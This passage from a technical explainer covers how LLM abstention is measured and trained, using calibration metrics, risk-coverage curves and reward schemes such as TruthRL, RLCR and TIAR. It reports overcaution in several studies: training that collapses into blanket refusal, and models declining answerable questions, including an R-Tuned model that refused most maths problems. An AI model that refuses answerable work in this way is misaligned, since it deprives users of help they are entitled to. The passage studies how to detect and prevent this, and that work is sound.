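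| | Always 90% confident | 95% confident when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 |

The model on the left does better on calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust, while the model on the right does better on the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the earlier example, the discerning model gets 0.17 and the one that always says 60% gets 0.24.

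But the Brier score also rewards knowledge. For a model with accuracy p, the score equals p(1 − p), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. The model on the left gets 0.09 + 0 − 0, and the one on the right gets 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16. So a model that is right 90% of the time but has no discernment scores better (0.09) than the discerning model with ten answers (0.17). Evaluators who report a Brier score should also report its three parts.

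Calibration still matters when the cutoff is set in advance. At L = 3, a model following the penalty rule should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The overconfident model would then give five answers, one of them wrong, and score 1 instead of a possible 3. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring, on a separate set of questions, how often the model is right at each stated confidence level.

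### Models with different accuracy

Risk-coverage curves can cross. Cacioli used the probabilities that small open models gave to the words of their own answers as a measure of confidence, on 5,000 trivia questions:

| Model | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, most confident half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 37% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 52% | 26% | 0.85 |

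Gemma answers the most questions correctly overall, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct makes fewer mistakes when each model answers only half of the questions. The base model has the highest AUC but also the highest error rate in both columns, because its good discernment didn't make up for its weaker knowledge. AUC alone is therefore a poor guide to which model to deploy.

Comparing the error rates of models that answer different shares of the questions is also misleading. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it is most confident about, so they recommend comparing error rates at the same coverage (the share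 of questions answered).

Some researchers summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is roughly the average of the error column (0.19 for the ten answers). In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this area gives too much weight to confident errors. With ten answers, a mistake in the most confident answer adds 0.29 to the area, while a mistake in the least confident adds 0.01. They propose plotting wrong answers as a share of all questions instead, which reduces the effect of a mistake in the most confident answer from 0.29 to 0.10. Refusing questions at random lowers that share at any single level of coverage, but it doesn't improve a model's result here because the area covers every level from none to all.

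Either area still mixes knowledge with discernment. Traub and colleagues consider this an advantage, since users want few undetected errors however a system achieves that, and they criticise AUC for ignoring accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) treats this mixing as a drawback. Across 523 image classifiers, AUC had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), while the area under the risk-coverage curve could favour a model with more errors at most levels of coverage just because that model was more accurate overall. AUC is better for separating discernment from knowledge, provided that accuracy and the curve are reported with it.

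### Meta-d′ and true/false tests

In a true/false test, a model can give a verdict and then rate its confidence in it. Both depend on the same assessment of the claim, so a model's confidence will also separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones better when the claims are easy for it. An ideal judge with a neutral cutoff, whose confidence uses all the available evidence, would have a confidence AUC of 0.66 at a d′ of 1 and 0.90 at a d′ of 3.

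Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the verdicts and 0 if they reflect none of it.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing. DeepSeek had a higher AUC but a lower M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral had when judging whether they came from speech or writing. DeepSeek's AUC was higher because its task was much easier.

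Meta-d′ doesn't suit open questions, where the model doesn't choose between two options. Some researchers apply it anyway by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of results, which forces the M-ratio close to 1.

### Whether temperature changes the cutoff

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If raising it only changed the model's cutoff, developers could use it to adjust caution without affecting discernment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, an earlier study by Cacioli from March 2026, tested whether temperature works this way in three small open models. Each model answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total.

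Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the cutoff, but it also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy in every combination of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B-Base on trivia questions, c went from −2.51 to −1.43, AUC from 0.75 to 0.86 and accuracy from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the model isn't judging the same items with a different cutoff. The study attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of word probabilities rather than better knowledge.

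The rise in AUC is less certain than the fall in accuracy. Cacioli later found that the automatic scorer had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The follow-up closed about half of the gap between the scorer and human graders. In it, the usefulness of confidence hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of four models, all except Llama-3-8B-Base.

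The correction also reversed the first study's ranking of Mistral-7B as more discerning than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the follow-up's data, the old scorer gave Mistral an AUC of 0.86 and Llama 0.83, while the corrected scorer gave Mistral 0.79 and Llama 0.83. Mistral wrote the longest answers, so the old scorer had marked many of its confident, correct answers as errors.

### Selective answering in eleven models

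In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested a way to make models withhold doubtful answers. The model lists the facts it needs for a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol ran eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with and without this procedure.

With a threshold of 90%, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 11.5%, so the models showed some discernment. However, only 31% of the withheld questions were ones the models had got wrong without the procedure. If those earlier results are taken as a guide to what each model could answer, d′ is roughly 0.75.

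The procedure removed about 4 wrong answers and 8 correct ones per 100 questions, so it raises a model's score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the credit for a correct one. On a set of harder, open-ended questions that five of the models also took, wrong answers fell from 41% to 27% and correct ones only from 59% to 56%, so the procedure would raise the score at any penalty above about a quarter of that credit. Some of that gain may come from better answers, since listing the necessary facts could help a model to answer as well as to abstain.

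### Where the confidence comes from

A flat curve can mean that a model has no discernment, or that the evaluator used a poor measure of its confidence. Evaluators commonly measure confidence by asking the model to state it as a number, reading the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, or sampling several answers and checking how well they agree.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares stated confidence with word probabilities. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, with no information about the next step. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that don't reason before answering, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

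Stated confidence predicted whether a model would later answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average across eight models. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to stand by the answer. The comparison with word probabilities is less clear for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven tests. The probability of a final answer may capture little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

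Word probabilities also favour familiar phrasing. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, models often gave a lower probability to the answer key's wording of the correct answer than to their own wrong answer. The correct answers received clearly higher probabilities than wrong ones only when the study picked the wrong answers at random.

Confidence measures based on repeated sampling can identify wrong answers much better than word probabilities do. Zhang and colleagues withheld the same number of answers using different measures of confidence, in nine combinations of models and question sets. When they used average word probabilities, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when they used semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. The measures were applied to identical answers, so the difference came only from the choice of measure,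 though sampling several answers takes more computation.

Having a model check its own answer is less dependable. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-1.5B was scored on the half of its ARC-Challenge benchmark answers with the highest confidence. Its error rate was 46% when confidence was measured by average word probabilities and 32% when it was measured by self-checking. But on TruthfulQA, self-checking made two other models worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

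### Round numbers

Models tend to give their confidence as one of a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

Below 68% coverage, Gemini's confidence therefore doesn't distinguish between answers, and its curve is flat at an error rate of about 21%. If the evaluator's software breaks ties by question order and the easy questions come first, the curve will show discernment that isn't there. Averaging over many random orders avoids this. Coarse confidence also limits how precisely a threshold can control coverage. In Şenol's experiment, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 94.3%.

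Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 raised the M-ratio of every model they tested, in Gemini's case from 0.74 to 0.79. They calculated the M-ratio in the way Cacioli objects to, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the scale is easy to try.

### Confidence that the model does not act on

A good curve shows what a model could achieve if its least confident answers were withheld, but not that the model will withhold them itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. Even at the highest penalties, the models almost never abstained, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

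Wang and colleagues then applied the penalty rule to the models' stated confidences. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a penalty-adjusted scale, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. But every score was still negative, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51% and the rule required at least 91% to answer, so it probably came close to zero by answering very few questions. Refusing at random also raises scores that start far below zero, so the improvement is weak evidence that the confidences distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

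These results seem to conflict with Kumaran's, in which stated confidence predicted abstention fairly well. Both can hold if confidence affects which answers a model withholds but the penalty has little effect on how many it withholds. Models can respond to stakes in other settings. When Servajean and Servajean warned that one of two verdicts was risky, GPT-5 moved its cutoff well away from that verdict in all three tasks.

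To check whether a model acts on its confidence, an evaluator can rerun the questions with abstention allowed and plot the model's coverage and error rate as a point on the same chart as the curve. A point above the curve means that the model chooses which questions to answer less well than the confidence measure would. A point below it means that the model chooses better than the measure would, or that its answers have improved.

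Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations in models trained to abstain. The trained models' points were mostly below the original models' curves. However, 84% of the answers they withheld were ones the original model had got wrong, almost the same as the 85% that semantic entropy achieved without such training. Most of their remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

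## Training models to discern instead of refusing

Developers can also use scoring rules as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a grader rewards each response, and training makes the kinds of response that earn higher rewards more likely. Whether the model learns to discern or just refuse depends on the reward and on how well the model can already tell whether its own answers are correct.

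Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a model would get 30% of the questions right. If it lacks the discernment to separate those questions from the rest, its expected score for each answer is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Its best policy is then to abstain every time, so training with this penalty teaches it blanket refusal.

Now suppose the same model can sort 700 questions into 200 that it answers with 80% accuracy and 500 that it answers with 10% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is still 30%.

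| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Total reward, L = 1 | Total reward, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 210 | 490 | −280 | −2,240 |
| Answer only the 200 | 160 | 40 | +120 | −40 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 1, the model does best by answering only the 200 questions, which loses 50 correct answers but avoids 450 wrong ones. At L = 5, it needs to be 83% sure to answer, so even this discerning model should refuse everything. A training run can therefore end in blanket refusal either because the model has too little discernment or because the penalty is too high for the discernment it has.

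### Refusals lost and refusals overlearned

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than a refusal. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Shi, Zhao and Song measured how this training affected four small open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable maths word problems before the training and 8% after it.

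They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. The model earned a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one. With this mix, Qwen refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 50% instead of 57% on a set of competition problems.

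The share of unanswerable problems affects whether a model gains by refusing everything. With a 10% share, a model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would average 0.10 by always refusing and 0.9 times its accuracy by always answering, so answering scores higher if its accuracy is above 11%. With a 50% share, always refusing would average 0.50, and always answering couldn't beat that. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

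The maths results are good evidence of better discernment, because Qwen refused far more unanswerable problems and still solved most of the others. The factual results are not good evidence of it. Qwen refused 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but Shi and colleagues left out the answerable ones, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. The training also contained no factual questions, and some of its labels were wrong. Reviewers found that o3-mini had succeeded with only 87% of the problems they sampled, so the reward sometimes favoured refusing a solvable problem.

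*R-Tuning* (2023) trains refusal more directly. Developers find questions that the model gets wrong, relabel them "I don't know" and train the model on the new labels. Its models refused 87% to 99% of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions, but a model that refused every question would again have scored 100%.

In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using factual questions and then tested the model on GSM8K. It declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%. Some of the refusals may reflect lost ability rather than excessive caution, because ordinary supervised training on the same factual questions, without any refusals, also cut accuracy to 16.3%. Making the R-Tuned model guess on the problems it declined would have shown how many it could still solve.

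### Three-way rewards

TruthRL uses the +1, 0, −1 reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1, a group with no correct answers would give the model nothing to learn from. With the three-way reward, abstaining scores above average when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and below average when it has more correct ones.

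Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are Llama's average results without access to retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Two-way reward (+1, −1) | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
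| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL led the model to abstain about equally often. When it answered, the R-Tuned model was no more accurate than the original, as if it had refused at random. The TruthRL model, by contrast, gave about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions and 33 fewer wrong ones.

This is much better than blanket refusal, but it doesn't prove that training raised discernment. The original model may already have had lower confidence in its wrong answers, so a stricter cutoff alone would have removed mostly errors. To test this, Wei and colleagues would have needed to plot the original model's risk-coverage curve and read off its error rate at TruthRL's coverage of 51.5%, as Zhang and colleagues did for other trained models. They found, however, that majority voting over several responses made the untrained model answer more accurately and abstain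 more often, so it had some discernment that didn't show in its single answers.

In the reported results on difficult questions, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong only 15.5%. Almost no method could answer these questions, so a model that always abstained would have had a perfect result, with no wrong answers.

Another experiment changed the reward for abstaining. Here Llama answered CRAG questions with retrieved documents:

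| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Net score, L = 1 | Net score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they scored the models with a penalty for wrong answers of L = 1, which matches that reward. At L = 3, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does best. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 63% of the removed answers were correct. Raising a model's confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75% should remove answers that are right between 50% and 75% of the time, so a higher threshold is enough to explain the change.

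### What higher penalties do

*Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate copies of a model, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The first test used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

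At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything. At a penalty of 10, stopping training at about step 80 would have produced a model that abstained on nearly everything, including 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones.

Even a model that abstains selectively can decline many questions it could answer. When the researchers asked the model trained at a penalty of 1 to try again after each abstention, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

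On hard competition maths, the researchers trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers per 100 problems and one correct answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers and 25 correct ones. The increase is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

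Assuming the models trained with a penalty could solve the same problems as the model trained without one, d′ is about 2.2 at a penalty of 1 and 1.3 at a penalty of 10. The heavier penalty clearly made the model more cautious, but there is no sign that it made the model more discerning. These estimates are rough because each training run may change which problems a model can solve. Making every trained model guess on the problems it declined would give more reliable estimates.

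### TIAR

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the three-way reward to the difficulty of each question. The program samples eight responses and calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are correct. After GRPO compares the rewards, the program adds 1 − 2p̂ to the resulting score for each abstention. If one attempt is right and five are wrong, each abstention gains 0.67, and if five are right and one is wrong, it loses 0.67. Abstaining still becomes the better choice when accuracy falls below 50%, so TIAR gives a stronger push on clear cases without changing the cutoff.

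Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench. For Llama, training with TIAR gave a higher F1 than training with TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, TIAR would win on at least 17 of them 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost identical (72.6% and 72.7%). On questions with false premises, both versions failed to abstain 53% of the time.

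According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories. But in the paper's main results, which use one dataset per category, it has the best F1 without a tie in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen. One apparent gain for Llama, a rise in precision from 92.0% to 95.8%, could come from one fewer incorrect abstention, since 23 correct out of 25 is 92.0% and 23 out of 24 is 95.8%.

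These results don't show that TIAR raised discernment, or even that it moved the cutoff. Each model comes from a single training run, so chance could explain differences of this size. A better test would have used several runs per model and reported the share of answerable questions declined in each.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is:

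reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the subtracted term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. A model whose chance of being right is p maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence q = p, which gives an expected reward of p².

This removes the incentive for blanket refusal. The model that gets 30% right and can't tell which answers are right scores 0.09 per question if it always states 30%, and 0 if it always states 0%. Discernment raises the score to 0.19 if the model can sort its questions into the 80% and 10% groups.

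Damani and colleagues show that scoring confidence with a logarithmic rule, which has no limit on its penalty, can reward deliberate mistakes. If this rule replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model would have a reason to give useless answers to difficult questions, which is a form of blanket refusal.

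Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it removed. The comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model and measure of confidence | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | AUC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
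| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also raised the model's discernment, as measured by stated confidence alone, from none to a fair amount. But the word probabilities of the ordinary model's answers already separated right from wrong slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so on HotpotQA, RLCR seems to have taught the model to report information it already had. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better than the probabilities, which is stronger evidence of a real gain.

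The number of correct answers a user would lose depends on the cutoff applied afterwards. Damani and colleagues would have needed to report correct and wrong answers at several cutoffs to show how the number changes.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward in a different way. They wanted a model that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t chosen by the user. They first picked a random t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model's behavior hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even when t was zero.

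Wu and colleagues blame noisy training. Large penalties may also have contributed, since an error loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that ignored the threshold would then do best to abstain whenever it had any doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* also reports on a model that was told the penalty during training, but it responded only weakly.

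Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and averaged a rescaled reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. The resulting reward is algebraically identical to RLCR's. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and compared it with a copy trained only for correct answers. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and accuracy from 36% to 40%. Because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, this is fairly strong evidence of greater discernment, at least in the model's stated confidence.

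Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, AUC rose from 0.56 in the original model to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. But the 50% confidence threshold carried over badly. With it, the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of the questions, whereas refusing every question would have scored 94%. At least 40% of its responses were wrong answers given with 50% confidence or more. A developer would have to recalibrate the confidences before using them on a new subject.

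Wu and colleagues also plot the share of withheld answers that would have been correct, a measure that other training papers could adopt. At a threshold t, this share should stay below t.

### Stating the reward only in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt instead of training the model. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs and lists five principles about truthfulness and evidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, so they could count how many errors it had avoided by abstaining and how many correct answers it had given up.

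These counts give d′ and c for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, by the method used earlier for SimpleQA. H is the share of questions the model chose to answer among those it could get right, and F is the same share among those it couldn't.

| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 94% | 60% | 0.34 | 1.32 | −0.91 |
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 90% | 52% | 0.38 | 1.23 | −0.66 |
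| +1, −100, +0.4 | 91% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| +1, −1, +40 | 68% | 22% | 0.45 | 1.22 | +0.15 |
| +1, −1, +0.4, with the principles | 81% | 36% | 0.44 | 1.22 | −0.26 |

Adding the principles raised H − F, which Zong and colleagues use to judge abstentions, but did not raise d′. They conclude that the model became better at choosing what to decline, but the payoffs and the principles moved only the cutoff, and H − F improved because the cutoff had been too lax. Even when abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, so that the model should never have answered, it still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given.

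The results for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct are more favourable. When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions, which is blanket refusal. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 45%. It kept 81% of its correct answers, compared with 64% when the researchers withheld the same number of answers by stated confidence, and it also gave fewer wrong ones. Because both methods answered the same number of questions, a stricter cutoff can't explain the difference.

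### How a model decides whether to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models for the decision to answer or abstain. Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other word. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

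The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models contained useful information about which questions to decline. But the models still favored answering over declining for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then added pressure to open or close all of the gates, and kept the components whose gates resisted, about 5% of them in a typical model. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

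Amplifying either kind changes the model's behaviour:

| Intervention | Answerable questions answered (H) | Unanswerable questions answered (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 30% | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Amplify components that favour answering | 79% | 42% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Amplify components that favour abstaining | 59% | 20% | 1.07 | +0.32 |
| Let a small classifier decide | 87% | About 25% | About 1.8 | −0.2 |

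Amplification moved the cutoff and barely changed discernment. The d′ values are approximate because they come from averages over all the models. The classifier in the last row reads the same components separately instead of using their sum, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. Its F follows from its 81% accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model did not change, so the gain came from better use of information already in it.

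The classifier may have learned some features of its training sets, since its advantage in accuracy fell from 12 points to 7 on two sets it hadn't seen. One was SelfAware, where many of the answers can be guessed from the wording alone. Nguyen and colleagues studied why models answer unanswerable questions, so the same components may not explain why models guess at answerable questions when they don't know the answer. Comparing the components before and after training with a three-way reward could show whether the training strengthens the late signal or just makes abstaining easier.

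### A checklist for training

1. **Include matched answerable items.** Pair each unanswerable training question with an answerable version, in every subject where the model may abstain. Calculate what constant refusal would earn on the mix, and change the mix or the reward if answering everything earns less.
2. **Use several penalties.** Start with one low enough that the model's most reliable answers still earn a positive reward. Test each trained model at every penalty, not just the one used to train it.
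3. **Track lost correct answers separately.** At each checkpoint, make the model guess on the questions it declined. Record the errors avoided and the correct answers lost as two numbers, because a combined score can hide a temporary or permanent collapse into refusal.
4. **Compare with the original model at equal coverage.** Withhold the original model's least confident answers until it answers as many questions as the trained one. If its error rate is then the same, training has only moved the cutoff.
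5. **Repeat the training and change the subject.** Small gains need several runs, and a model trained on maths needs a test with both answerable and unanswerable factual questions.
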